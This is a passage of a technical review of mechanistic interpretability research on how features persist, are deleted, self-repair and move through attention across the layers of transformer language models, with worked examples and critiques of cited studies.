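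Comparing the directions of the two probes also doesn't fully establish whether the write they detect has changed. The best direction for reading a feature depends on what else is in the stream, as with "about cats" and "happy" in the previous section, so two probes can differ even when the write is unchanged.

Belrose and colleagues ran a transfer test of this kind with their lenses. They took the correction learned at each layer of Pythia 12B, applied it at the other layers, and measured how much the loss rose. The rise was usually small, especially between neighbouring layers. It was larger between layers whose states varied along different directions (the rank correlation between the rise in loss and the similarity of these directions was −0.78). This suggests that the representation drifts gradually rather than switching to a new code at each layer. However, each correction covers the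 whole prediction, so the test can't show whether some features keep their direction throughout while others change direction quickly.

The one abrupt change came at layer 4, where two coordinates with very large variance appeared and dominated the comparison until the team removed them. Lenses trained on layers with these coordinates transferred worse to layers without them than the other way round.

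### Matching features across layers

Sparse autoencoders make it possible to follow many features at once without choosing them beforehand. The researcher trains a separate dictionary at each layer. For a feature with direction $f$ at one layer, she computes the cosine similarity with every direction $d_k$ in the neighbouring layer's dictionary and takes the largest:

$$s = \max_k\, (f \cdot d_k)$$

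If $s$ exceeds a threshold, she counts the two as the same feature. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) used a stricter rule that gives every feature exactly one partner, even a feature with no real counterpart. It found that features become harder to match accurately when more than about 100 are active at once.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) report matching rates for GPT-2 small (12 layers) and Gemma-2-2B (26 layers) in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* They counted a cosine similarity of at least 0.3 as a match. They also compared the subspaces spanned by the 50 main directions of adjacent dictionaries, on a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (identical).

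| Step | GPT-2 small: matched | GPT-2 small: subspace | Gemma-2-2B: matched | Gemma-2-2B: subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer 0 to 1 | 13% | 0.26 | 17% | 0.23 |
| layer 1 to 2 | 84% | 0.95 | 48% | 0.36 |
| later steps | 60–70% | 0.92–0.96 | over 95% | 0.34–0.51 |

Both models show a sharp break after layer 0. After that, which model is more stable depends on the measure. If each GPT-2 feature had a 65% chance of surviving each step, it would last about three layers on average, while a Gemma feature with a 95% chance would last about 20. But Gemma's main subspaces overlap much less than GPT-2's.

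The threshold is also loose. Directions with a cosine similarity of 0.3 are about 73 degrees apart, so a probe along the old direction would pick up only 30% of the new feature's strength. If GPT-2's 24,576 dictionary directions were random, the closest would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15, so a match at 0.3 is unlikely to be chance. But it doesn't show that the feature kept the same direction, and after several such matches in a row, the last direction can be unrelated to the first.

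The break after layer 0 is also weaker evidence of lost information than it seems. Cho and colleagues suggest that layer 0 mostly encodes which token is at the position, before attention brings in context. The skip connection carries that information forward, but a dictionary trained at layer 1 must also represent what the first layers have added, and it may use most of its entries for that.

### Active at both layers?

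The dictionaries for two layers can contain the same direction even if the feature is never active at both layers on the same token. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024) tested for this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* by training a single autoencoder on the states from all layers, mainly for Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on.

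For a given token, a feature tended to be active at only one layer, but that layer varied between tokens. The spread over layers was about a hundred times as large for many tokens pooled together as for a single token. In larger models, features were active at more layers. Applying the tuned lens corrections beforehand made little difference, so the drift they correct doesn't seem to be the main reason features were active at only one layer per token.

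Much of this apparent conflict with the high matching rates may come from the autoencoder. Lawson and colleagues' default version rescales each state and then keeps only its 32 strongest features. In the earlier example based on GPT-2-XL, the sport component remained at 3.0 while its share of the stream's length fell from 30% to 6%. After rescaling, it could easily drop out of the top 32, although a linear probe would still find it. The experiment therefore comes closer to measuring how long a feature stays prominent than how long it stays readable.

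Crosscoders, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, allow for features that change direction. A crosscoder reads the states at several layers together and gives each feature one strength, but a separate direction for each layer:

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_l W_{enc}^{l}\, x_l + b\Big), \qquad \hat{x}_l = W_{dec}^{l}\, z + b_l$$

If "about sport" lies along s at layer 10 and along n at layer 20, one entry of $z$ can represent it at both layers. The lengths of that entry's directions show which layers the feature is present at. But because a crosscoder is designed to share one strength across layers, we can't use it to tell whether layer 20 still has the copy from layer 10 or a new one.

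### Kept or computed again

None of the methods so far shows whether a feature was kept from an earlier layer or computed again. A probe may find "about sport" at both layer 5 and layer 20 because what layer 5 wrote is still in the residual stream, or because layer 20 computed it again from the word "basketball".

Which features stay readable depends partly on what each step adds to the stream. The stream is a sum, so the reading along s is also a sum, with one term for the embedding and one for each step. Suppose layer 5 contributes 3.0, layer 12 contributes −2.5 and layer 20 contributes 2.5. The probe reads 3.0 after both layer 5 and layer 20, but 2.5 of the second reading comes from layer 20.

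To find out why layer 20 wrote the 2.5, the researcher removes layer 5's write and runs the later layers again. If layer 20 still writes 2.5, other information was enough to produce it. If layer 20 writes nothing, it depended on the early result, perhaps through another direction that a layer in between wrote to.

In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues did something similar on a large scale in Gemma 2 2B. For each feature active at the end of a layer, they looked for its closest match in the residual stream before the layer, in the attention output and in the MLP output. If only the match in the earlier stream was active, they counted the feature as carried over. If only a match in the attention or MLP output was active, they counted it as newborn. If the match in the earlier stream and a match in either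 output were active, they counted it as processed. If no match was active, they labelled it "from nowhere".

The labels were least certain up to about layer 5. The share of carried-over features rose from layer 16 on, and fewer features came from the MLP alone after layer 18. Late layers in this model therefore seem to create fewer new features and carry over more old ones.

The team then removed the closest match, at layers 6, 12 and 18, to see whether the feature would turn off. This worked much better than removing a random one of the five closest matches, so the similarities do reflect real dependence. Matches in the earlier stream had the most influence. When a feature had active matches in several places, removing one had less effect.

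Even this test doesn't fully distinguish keeping a feature from rewriting it. Removing a feature from the stream before a layer removes it from both the skip path and the layer's input. The result would therefore be the same whether the layer left the old feature alone or read it and wrote a fresh copy. Separating the two cases would require removing the feature from the skip path only, while letting attention and the MLP read the original state.

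A different intervention tests whether a later layer directly uses the vector that an earlier layer added to the residual stream. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, recorded this vector, subtracted it from the input of one later layer, and recomputed only that layer. The layers in between had run normally, so anything they had derived from the vector was still available. If the later layer's output changes, it was using the original vector directly. Subtracting the vectors that middle layers had added caused the largest changes. This is good evidence that layers use vectors added by earlier ones, but the ranking of layers may partly reflect the length of their vectors, because subtracting a longer vector disturbs the input more.

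### Following features through GPT-2 small

*Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream* traces individual features through the model by ablating them. Its author placed a sparse autoencoder at every layer, removed each feature in turn, and recorded how the features at the next layer changed. Keeping only the strongest effects left a few chains, each with one feature per layer.

GPT-2 small gives a closing parenthesis an 82% probability after the text "Copyright (C". This text had four chains. One seemed to be about being inside parentheses, one about acronyms, and two about words beginning with C. None started at the embedding, and the author suspects that attention wrote these features.

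The author then removed each chain on a new prompt that should involve the same feature and, for comparison, removed arbitrary features, one at each of the same layers. The last two columns give the change, in percentage points, in the probability of the token the model originally favoured.

| Chain | Layers | Favoured token | Chain removed | Arbitrary features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inside parentheses | 3–7 | ")" at 42.2% | −42.2 | −3.0 |
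| acronyms | 4–10 | "DI" at 99.9% | −80.7 | −1.5 |
| C-words, first chain | 3–9 | "NET" at 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.8 |
| C-words, second chain | 1–10 | "NET" at 14.9% | −14.9 | −14.9 |

The evidence for the first two chains is good, and it suggests that a useful feature can last five to seven layers in a 12-layer model. The evidence for the two C-word chains is weak, because removing arbitrary features did the same damage. The author also reports that keeping only the features in a chain ruined the output, so the chains aren't self-contained circuits. Each link shows only that one feature depends on the previous one, so a chain could be a feature that each layer rewrites.

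Cho and colleagues ran ablations on more models but on simpler features, each of which responds to a single word and its variants. Removing such a feature lowered the model's score for that word more than removing a comparable feature did. The difference was statistically significant in 178 of 208 layer tests. In the two Gemma models they compared in detail, removing late features affected the output more, while removing early ones caused 4 to 16 times as much total disruption in later layers.

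They describe early features as anchors for what follows. However, in a 26-layer model, an average layer in the first quarter has about seven times as many layers after it as one in the last quarter. If the total adds up the effects on all later layers, much of the difference could come from how many there are.

The results also depend on the dictionary. With the dictionaries for the larger Gemma models, the word kept roughly its old rank in the logit lens at the same layer after 62–71% of removals. With the LlamaScope dictionaries, it did so after 96–98%, so a feature may seem dispensable there only because several others hold the same information. In these full-depth tests, the LlamaScope dictionaries belonged to different models, so the models could be partly responsible for the difference.

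### Heads that preserve and heads that compose

Some attention heads might specialise in passing information on while others combine it. Zhang and colleagues tried to tell the two kinds apart in Qwen3-8B by having the model answer ten school mathematics problems. They recorded the length of every head's output vector at each generated token. For each pair of heads, they measured how well the two lengths at one token predicted the two lengths at the next.

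They split this predictive information into parts. A pair of heads scores high on preservation if both carry the same information, so that either one alone can predict the next value of either. It scores high on composition if the information is available only from the two heads' values together. For example, each value alone might predict little, while the difference between them predicts the next difference. A head's final score is its average composition minus its average preservation across all pairs.

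Composition heads were most common in the middle layers and preservation heads in the outer ones, and the pattern was the same in four other models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In Gemma3-12B-IT, removing composition heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing preservation heads reduced it less, so the score identifies heads that matter for this task.

The word "preservation" overstates what the score shows. The score uses only the length of each output across steps in the generated text, whereas a feature's lifetime is measured across layers. A head that copied a different name at every token could score high if the lengths followed a regular pattern. Removing preservation heads has a weak effect, which would also be expected if the heads duplicate each other, whatever they carry.

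The team used probes to test the content more directly. They took sequences such as "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil", which follow the same pattern with different words, then trained probes to identify the pattern on one vocabulary and tested them on the other. These probes worked best in the middle layers, where probes for token identity did worse. The probes read only what each layer added to the stream, so the result shows that middle layers add more information about patterns and less about particular words. Information about the words from earlier layers could still be fully readable in the stream.

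### Phases across depth, and what lasts

Other studies also find that the middle layers differ from the outer ones. Lombardo and colleagues compared the main directions that their lens corrections use at adjacent layers. On average, the similarity rose over the first 20% of layers, stayed roughly level for the next 59%, and fell over the last 21%. In deeper models, most of the additional layers were in the middle phase. Laptev and colleagues place the first boundary in Gemma 2 2B at about the same relative depth, after layer 5 of 26, but the second earlier, around layer 16.

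*StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) linked each token to the earlier token with the most similar state. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the resulting groups followed neighbouring words most closely in the middle layers and less closely afterwards. These three measures have little in common, so their rough agreement makes the phases more credible. But Lombardo and colleagues' evidence is correlational, and a stable set of directions doesn't guarantee that the individual features in it are stable.

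The strongest evidence of features lasting across layers is for token identity. In GPT-2 small, single-token features persisted further above chance than other features, with an average z-score of 10.7 against 4.0. A z-score measures distance from chance in standard deviations, so it can't be converted into a number of layers. The logit lens also finds input tokens in most layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, which is consistent with this.

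The evidence for topics is more indirect. Laptev and colleagues tried to stop Gemma 2 2B from writing about physics. Removing ten physics-related features was less effective than also removing their matches in other layers. So a family of related features probably represents the topic at many depths, and later layers may have recomputed some of them. Cho and colleagues compare single-token features only with all other features as a group, so their results don't show how long features for language or grammar last in comparison.

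## How later layers delete stored information, and how models compensate for damage

Later layers delete some features from the residual stream by reading the amount stored along a feature's direction and writing back its negative. If the stream holds 3.0 units along the "about sport" direction s and an attention head writes −3.0 along s, the total becomes zero and later layers can no longer read the feature there.

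Normalisation makes it hard to get the amount right, because the head reads the feature only relative to the stream's length. Suppose normalisation scales the stream to length one, and the stream usually has a length of 10 before that. The head then reads 3.0 / 10 = 0.3, and training can give it weights that multiply this by −10, so it writes −3.0. In a text where the stream has a length of 12, the head reads 0.25 and writes −2.5, leaving 0.5 units. Where the length is 8, it reads 0.375 and writes −3.75, leaving −0.75. A head tuned to the length $c$ turns a feature of strength $a$ into

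$$a\left(1 - \frac{c}{\lVert x \rVert}\right)$$

In both examples at most a quarter of the original remains, so normalisation is more of an obstacle to complete deletion than to useful deletion. Even complete deletion should be easy at the marker that opens every text, because that position can't attend to any other and so its stream is always the same. Heimersheim and Turner make this prediction in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*.

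### Catching a deletion

A neuron that deletes s has to read along s and write along −s, so its input and output weights should point in nearly opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues found some MLP neurons like this. For an attention head, the corresponding evidence is a large negative eigenvalue of $W_O W_V$. If $W_O W_V s = -\lambda s$, a head that attends to its own position subtracts $\lambda$ times whatever it reads along s. They also found heads that have such eigenvalues and attend mostly to the current position. They treated these findings only as a hint of deletion, partly because a neuron or head with these weights may delete information only under certain conditions.

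Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, caught a deletion in a running model. They studied gelu-4l, a transformer with four layers and a stream of 512 dimensions. To follow a component's output $b$ through the stream $a$, they computed the projection ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

The ratio is 1 when the stream holds the full output and 0 when nothing is left along the output's direction. On 300 samples of training text, the ratio for one head in the first layer stayed near 1 until the end of the second layer, but its median was 0.12 after the attention step of the third layer.

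Six of the eight heads in the third layer wrote in the opposite direction. Together they removed a median of 90.7% of the first head's output. In the middle half of cases the figure ranged from 70% to 113%, so the heads often left a remainder and sometimes overshot, like the head in the example above. (Differences in what the heads attend to could produce the same spread.)

To test whether the six heads would have written these vectors without reading the first head's output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the input to the six heads' values and changed nothing else. The ratio stayed at 0.91, so most of the removal depended on reading the output. They didn't test whether other components use the freed directions afterwards, and the result covers one head in one small model.

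Such deletions can make direct logit attribution misleading. This common method multiplies a component's output by the unembedding to estimate which next tokens it makes more likely, and it assumes that the output survives until the last layer. For the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", it attributes a preference for "bottom" over "top" to the first-layer head. But when Janiak and colleagues gave that head unrelated text as input, the attribution did not change, so the head can't have been using the prompt. Its output happens to align with the unembedding of "bottom", and the six heads later remove most of it. On random text, the six heads' attributions cancelled about 61% of the first head's on average. Janiak and colleagues therefore recommend checking attributions by intervening on the component.

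### Deleting a prediction

In GPT-2 small, one head in the second-to-last layer mainly suppresses tokens that earlier layers predict and that already appear in the text. After "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers predict "love". The head attends from "and" back to "love" and lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war". McDougall, Conmy and colleagues worked out this mechanism from the head's weights in *Copy Suppression* (2023). For 95.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the residual stream predicts the token, the head attends to it more than to any other. For 84.7%, when the head attends to the token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most.

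McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except this mechanism, and 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. They could not say exactly when the head suppresses a token, or how strongly. The head removes the prediction of "love" at "and", but it doesn't change the word's own stream at its earlier position, which other heads can still read.

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) traces how such heads develop during the training of three language models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters, using sentences where the model should predict one name and not repeat another. For part of training, the models do worse than chance. When their performance is lowest, they already write the repeated name, but the heads that suppress it develop later. This order fits the idea that suppression corrects excessive copying.

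Small transformers that sort lists complicate that explanation. In the models studied in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), the copying head and the suppressing head are in the same layer, so the suppressing head can't read the copying head's output or react to an error in it. Instead, it seems to slightly adjust the copying head's results.

### Forgetting the pieces of a word

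The identity of individual tokens also seems to fade once a model has combined them into a word. Llama-2-7b splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means anything like north or east. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b to identify the token at a position or at a neighbouring one. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy on both the current and preceding tokens dropped quickly in the early layers, which did not happen at other positions. So the model may lose information about "Star" at the position of "Wars", while a probe can still identify "Star" at its own position.

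This shows that the tokens become harder to read, but they may still be recoverable. A state that represents "northeastern" determines how the tokenizer splits the word, so the tokens can be inferred from it even if no direction stands for "astern" any more. The probes also had to work at every kind of position. If the model encodes tokens along different directions at the ends of words, the probes could fail there even if nothing was deleted. Looking for heads or neurons that subtract the tokens would help settle whether the model deletes them, but Feucht and colleagues did not do this.

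They also used the drop in probe performance to search 500 Wikipedia articles for sequences that the models treat as units. About 45% of the sequences found with Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or names, compared with about 5% for Llama-3-8b. Many of the others were longer phrases or pieces of code. These might also be units, but there is no list of the model's real units to check them against. Token identity was among the longest-lasting features in GPT-2 small, so the fading may be specific to the ends of such units, or to the Llama models.

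### Why forgetting can help

Deletion can make the remaining features easier to read. In the earlier example of 410,000 features in 4,096 dimensions, deleting 50 of 100 active features would cut false alarms from about 280 to about one. This is a good reason to expect deletion in a crowded stream, but the evidence is indirect. Janiak and colleagues showed that heads clear a direction, but they did not show that the model benefits from the freed space.

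There is better evidence that models remove signals that would harm their predictions. McDougall and colleagues found that copy suppression lowers GPT-2 small's loss, because the token it suppresses is often wrong. The fading of "astern" could help in a similar way, since the token alone suggests ships. In such cases an early result disappears because later layers have better information, so a model that kept everything at full strength would probably predict worse.

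### Removing and swapping layers

Researchers can also damage a network themselves by removing layers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports that Veit and colleagues did this in 2016 to trained image-recognition networks with skip connections. Veit and colleagues found that the layers often did not depend on one another and that the paths with the most effect were short.

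The path expansion from the section on skip connections helps explain this. Removing one of 64 steps closes half of the $2^{64}$ paths, but it can remove much less than half of the effect. In the earlier example where every $J_l$ multiplies by 0.1, removing one step lowers the total factor by only 9%, from 446 to 405. A network without skip connections has only one path, which goes through every layer.

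Swapping two neighbouring steps should do even less, because only one of the four terms in their expansion changes, from $J_2 J_1$ to $J_1 J_2$. If each step responds to a small change in the stream by adding a change at most 0.1 times as large, the results of the two orders differ by at most 0.02 times the original change. The swap matters more when the second step relies heavily on what the first wrote. These calculations cover only small changes to the stream, so they give a reason to expect robustness but can't replace an experiment.

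Damage to one layer of a language model can also have surprisingly little effect on most later layers. McGrath and colleagues replaced the output of one attention layer at a time in a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters. In the examples they show, the direct contributions of most later attention layers to the model's preferred token hardly changed, but one later layer contributed much more than before.

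### Self-repair

This response is part of what researchers call self-repair. McGrath and colleagues measured it on 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as an athlete's sport. They compared each layer's direct effect with its total effect. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the score of the model's preferred token. The total effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let all later layers respond.

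For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because the replacement also disturbs later layers. Later attention layers sometimes contributed more after the damage, and late MLPs, which normally lower the preferred token's score, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses made up for about 70% of the loss. The model was trained without dropout, which randomly switches off components during training, so the compensation did not come from dropout.

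"Repair" is a misleading word for the MLPs' response, because no component puts anything back. Suppose an attention layer adds 1.0 to the score of "basketball" and a later MLP reads this and subtracts 0.7, leaving a net contribution of 0.3. If a researcher removes the attention layer's output, the MLP no longer subtracts the 0.7, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0, which looks like 70% repair.

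Normalisation can produce apparent repair without any response from later layers. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived the effect of removing a head that feeds only into the final stream:

$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the factors by which the final normalisation divides the stream before and after the removal, and $\Delta\text{direct}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the correct token's score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of that score, and removing the head shortens the stream so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by only 0.21. The other components' outputs are unchanged, but the normalisation now divides them by a smaller number.

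Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads in several families of models and found self-repair on ordinary text in all of them. The repair was incomplete on average and very uneven. Sometimes it overcompensated, so the model did better without the head. They attribute repair of about 30% of a head's direct effect to normalisation, but advise treating this figure as rough. In many cases, a few neurons also produced much of the repair. For one head in Llama-7B, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that responded varied from prompt to prompt.

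### Backups and brakes

Removing a component completely can't show whether a later component switches on in response or has been reacting to the first one all along. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the signal in steps. Four language models had to judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. For each pair of a true and a false statement, Ahmad and colleagues moved these neurons between their normal activation ($\lambda = 1$) and their activation on the opposite statement ($\lambda = -1$). They described the contribution $E$ of a later component to the verdict by a straight line:

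$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well.

For example, a neuron with own = 0.2 and $\gamma = -1$ contributes −0.8 in the normal run, so it suppresses the verdict. When the signal is removed ($\lambda = 0$), it contributes 0.2. A researcher who compared only these two runs would see a gain of 1.0 and might conclude that the neuron had started compensating for the damage, although it followed the same rule in both. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair in general is the removal of this kind of suppression.

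That conclusion goes too far, because the same equation can describe a backup. A component with own = 1 and $\gamma = -1$ contributes nothing in the normal run and 1.0 once the signal is gone. The straight line shows that the component responds gradually, but it still replaces what another component contributed. The experiments also cover mainly one task, in which normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses the team checked. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rushing and Nanda, because replacing an activation with its opposite may not reduce the norm of the residual stream as removing a head does.

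GPT-2 small does seem to have backups. The evidence is from texts like "John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", which should continue with "John". Three heads do most of the copying of the right name to the output. When McDougall and colleagues removed those three, two copy-suppressing heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair, because they no longer had a prediction to suppress. Other heads that had contributed little before began to push the output towards the right name.

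In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) identify such backups by looking for heads that matter more once the main heads are removed. Holding these heads' outputs fixed after removing the main ones sharply reduced GPT-2's preference for the right name, so the backups were supporting the answer. In eight other models, the method also chose better heads than matched random selections did.

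### Whether the lost content comes back

When a model tolerates damage because it holds real duplicates of an early result, it can still recover that result. Suppose two perpendicular directions both hold the sport feature, and the noise on each reading is 0.77 and independent of the other. Averaging the two readings lowers the noise to about 0.54, and if one copy disappears, the other still holds the same result.

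The experiments on self-repair mostly don't show duplicates of this kind. When a brake releases or normalisation enlarges the remaining outputs, the score recovers but the removed content stays missing. A backup head can restore the right name, but it does so by repeating the computation. Rushing and Nanda fed the backup heads the stream that the main copying heads normally read, which amounts to removing all the layers in between, and the backup heads began to copy names. So they seem to respond to information from before the main heads, and this kind of repair depends on that information remaining in the stream.

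Rushing and Nanda suggest that many layers work by improving a running guess at the next token, so a later layer can do a task that an earlier one left undone. They also note that heads that do basic jobs, such as looking up the previous token, don't seem to have backups, which is evidence against this as a general account.

A correct answer can also come from a different calculation. A model that has lost the seven in (3 + 4) * 2 could still get 14 by adding 3 * 2 and 4 * 2, so the correct answer doesn't show that the seven survived or that another layer restored it. McGrath and colleagues measured only the preferred token's score and left open whether later layers also replace the features that a damaged layer would have supplied. A researcher could test this by removing the seven from the layer's output, using a probe to look for a seven in later layers, and then removing whatever the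 probe finds to see whether the answer depends on it.

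## How attention passes stored information to later positions

Only attention heads can move information from one position's residual stream to another's. A result stored at "Jordan" can stay there through every layer, but it can't help predict the word after "plays" unless attention heads move it to the residual stream at "plays".

### Where a head reads and what it copies

A head gets its attention weights from the query $q_i = W_Q x_i$ and the keys $k_j = W_K x_j$ through a function called softmax:

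$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}$$

Here $d_h$ is the number of entries in a query or key. Suppose the scaled scores at "plays" are 4 for "Jordan" and 0 for both "Michael" and "plays". "Jordan" then gets a weight of $e^4 / (e^4 + 2) \approx 0.96$.

The information the head copies from "Jordan" depends on the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$. If the residual stream at "Jordan" is (1.0, 3.0), as in the first section, and $W_V$ reads along the sport direction s, the value is 3.0 and about 2.9 units reach "plays", while the surname component is not copied. $W_O$ can write the sport feature along a different direction, so a probe trained at "Jordan" may not detect the copy at "plays".

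A stored result therefore needs a matching key as well as a value. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, show this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Because the attention score is a product of two streams, they could split it into one term for each pair of a feature at the query and a feature at the key. One important feature at "Sally" represented the name of an aunt or uncle. When they removed it from the keys of selected heads but left the values unchanged, the model no longer retrieved "Sally" from the values and predicted generic aunts' names instead.

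This effect required changing roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. Changing fewer than half as many was enough when the attention weights of the other heads were frozen, which suggests that other heads normally compensate, as in self-repair.

A value is also the same for every position that reads it. Elhage and colleagues found a side effect of this in one-layer models. A head that makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at" also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because the later word ("in" or "at") can change how strongly the head attends to "keep" but not the value it reads there.

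### How much of the stream fits into the values

Elhage and colleagues report that a head is typically between a tenth and a hundredth as wide as the stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, $W_V$ turns 4,096 numbers into 128 for each head. Any features along at least 3,968 mutually perpendicular directions in the stream therefore have no effect on a given head's value.

Different heads can read different directions, so it is fairer to compare the stream with all the values a layer stores for one position. The table uses the models' published configurations.

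| Model | Stream width | Numbers behind the values, per layer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 768 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 1,024 | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 1,024 | 12.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7,168 | 512 | 7% |

Newer models save memory by shrinking the K/V cache. Llama 3.1 8B uses grouped-query attention, where each layer has 32 query heads but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four query heads share each set. DeepSeek-V3 uses latent attention, which stores one vector of 512 numbers per position and computes the values of all heads from it. Those values have 16,384 entries in total, but they can't contain more information than that vector.

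Janus's essay claims that values pass on the stream without a significant reduction in dimensions. For a single layer, this could be true of GPT-2 small, but it is wrong for the other three models. In the earlier example of 50 active features in 4,096 dimensions, interference on a reading was about 0.11. If the values compress the stream into 1,024 numbers without favouring any feature, interference rises to $\sqrt{50/1024} \approx 0.22$. With 410,000 features and a threshold of 0.5, this raises the expected number of false alarms from about one to about 4,800. A layer's values can still pass on many features with little interference, but only if training has selected which ones.

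The claim is more plausible for several layers taken together. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers that store a total of 32,768 value entries for each position, eight times the width of the stream. If the stream changes little over four layers, the value matrices of those layers could in principle cover all 4,096 dimensions. Measurements would be needed to show whether trained models divide the dimensions this way, and the essay includes none.

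Some recent models don't keep separate values in most layers. In Kimi K3, as Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) describe it in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, 69 of the 93 layers use linear attention, which has a memory of fixed size. In its simplest form, such a layer adds up the products of all keys and values in one matrix and reads from the sum:

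$$S = \sum_j k_j v_j^T, \qquad S^T q = \sum_j (k_j \cdot q)\, v_j$$

If all keys have length one and are perpendicular, a query equal to $k_3$ returns exactly $v_3$. However, keys with 128 entries allow only 128 perpendicular directions. With 1,000 random keys, the interference from the other values would be about $\sqrt{1000/128} \approx 2.8$ times as large as the wanted value. This is another case of superposition, in which positions rather than features share the space. Kimi K3's linear layers reduce the interference by overwriting old entries and letting others decay, so they also lose information. Exact details from much earlier positions probably have to come through the other 24 layers, which use latent attention.

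### The one-way rule

A layer can't read what higher layers computed at earlier positions, so later positions can use a result from a high layer only in the few layers above it. If layer 20 of a 32-layer model determines at the token "Jordan" that the text is about the player, later positions can use this result only in the last 12 layers.

The last layer's output never enters the K/V cache, because no attention step follows it. It can influence later positions only through the token the model emits. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so one token carries at most 17 bits, whereas the final residual stream of the 8B model is 65,536 bits at 16 bits per number.

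While the model processes a prompt, the last layer's results can't reach later positions even by this route, because the next token is already in the text and the model's prediction has no effect on what follows. The exception is the final position of the prompt, where the model generates its first token.

The rule also limits how many steps can build on one another. If a head at position 50 uses a result from position 40, position 60 can use what that head wrote only in higher layers. A chain can't have more steps than the model has layers, even in a text of a million tokens, unless the model writes intermediate results into the text.

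### Why many paths don't add capacity

Janus counts the paths between two points in the network that are $n$ layers and $m$ positions apart. Information can go up and to the right in any order, which gives

$$C(m+n, n) = \frac{(m+n)!}{m!\,n!}$$

paths. For $m = 2$ and $n = 1$ there are three. The information passes through two attention layers and has to move two positions in total, so it can cover both positions in the lower layer, both in the upper layer, or one in each. For $m = n = 10$, there are 184,756 paths.

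The formula is correct and doesn't even include the choice of head at each step. Kamath and colleagues point out that the number of possible paths through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Calculating each path's contribution was impractical, so they traced features only from one layer to the next.

But the paths all start from the same vector and end in the same stream. Suppose we hold the attention weights fixed and ignore the MLPs and normalisation. Each path then multiplies the starting vector $x$ by some matrix $P$, and the stream at the end receives

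$$P_1 x + P_2 x + \dots + P_{184756}\, x = (P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_{184756})\, x$$

A single matrix could have the same effect as all these paths combined. If the stream has 4,096 dimensions, at most 4,096 independent numbers from $x$ can arrive, whether there are three paths or 184,756. MLPs make the paths non-linear, but what arrives still has to fit into one vector, along with everything else the stream holds.

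Janus suggests that the redundancy helps with faithful reconstruction. It could help if the noise in each copy were independent, but many of these paths run through the same streams and pick up the same noise, which averaging can't remove. Janus also suggests that differences between the copies encode how the states have changed. This is possible, but information about the differences needs room in the same stream.

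### Averaging and crowded contexts

A head returns a weighted average of the values, so it can also mix results that were separate in the cache. If it gives equal weight to a position with 3.0 units of sport and one with −1.0, it returns 1.0, as it would for two positions with 1.0 each. Another head may be able to distinguish the two cases. Beckmann and Butlin count 64,000 links in Llama 3 70B, but each query head reduces its 100 vectors to one, so less information reaches a position than that count suggests.

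Longer texts make it harder for a head to single out one position. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so the small weights on irrelevant positions add up. Suppose one position has a score of 5 and all others have 0. That position gets 60% of the weight in a text of 100 tokens, but only 1.5% in a text of 10,000. To get 60% in the longer text, it would need a score of about 9.6.

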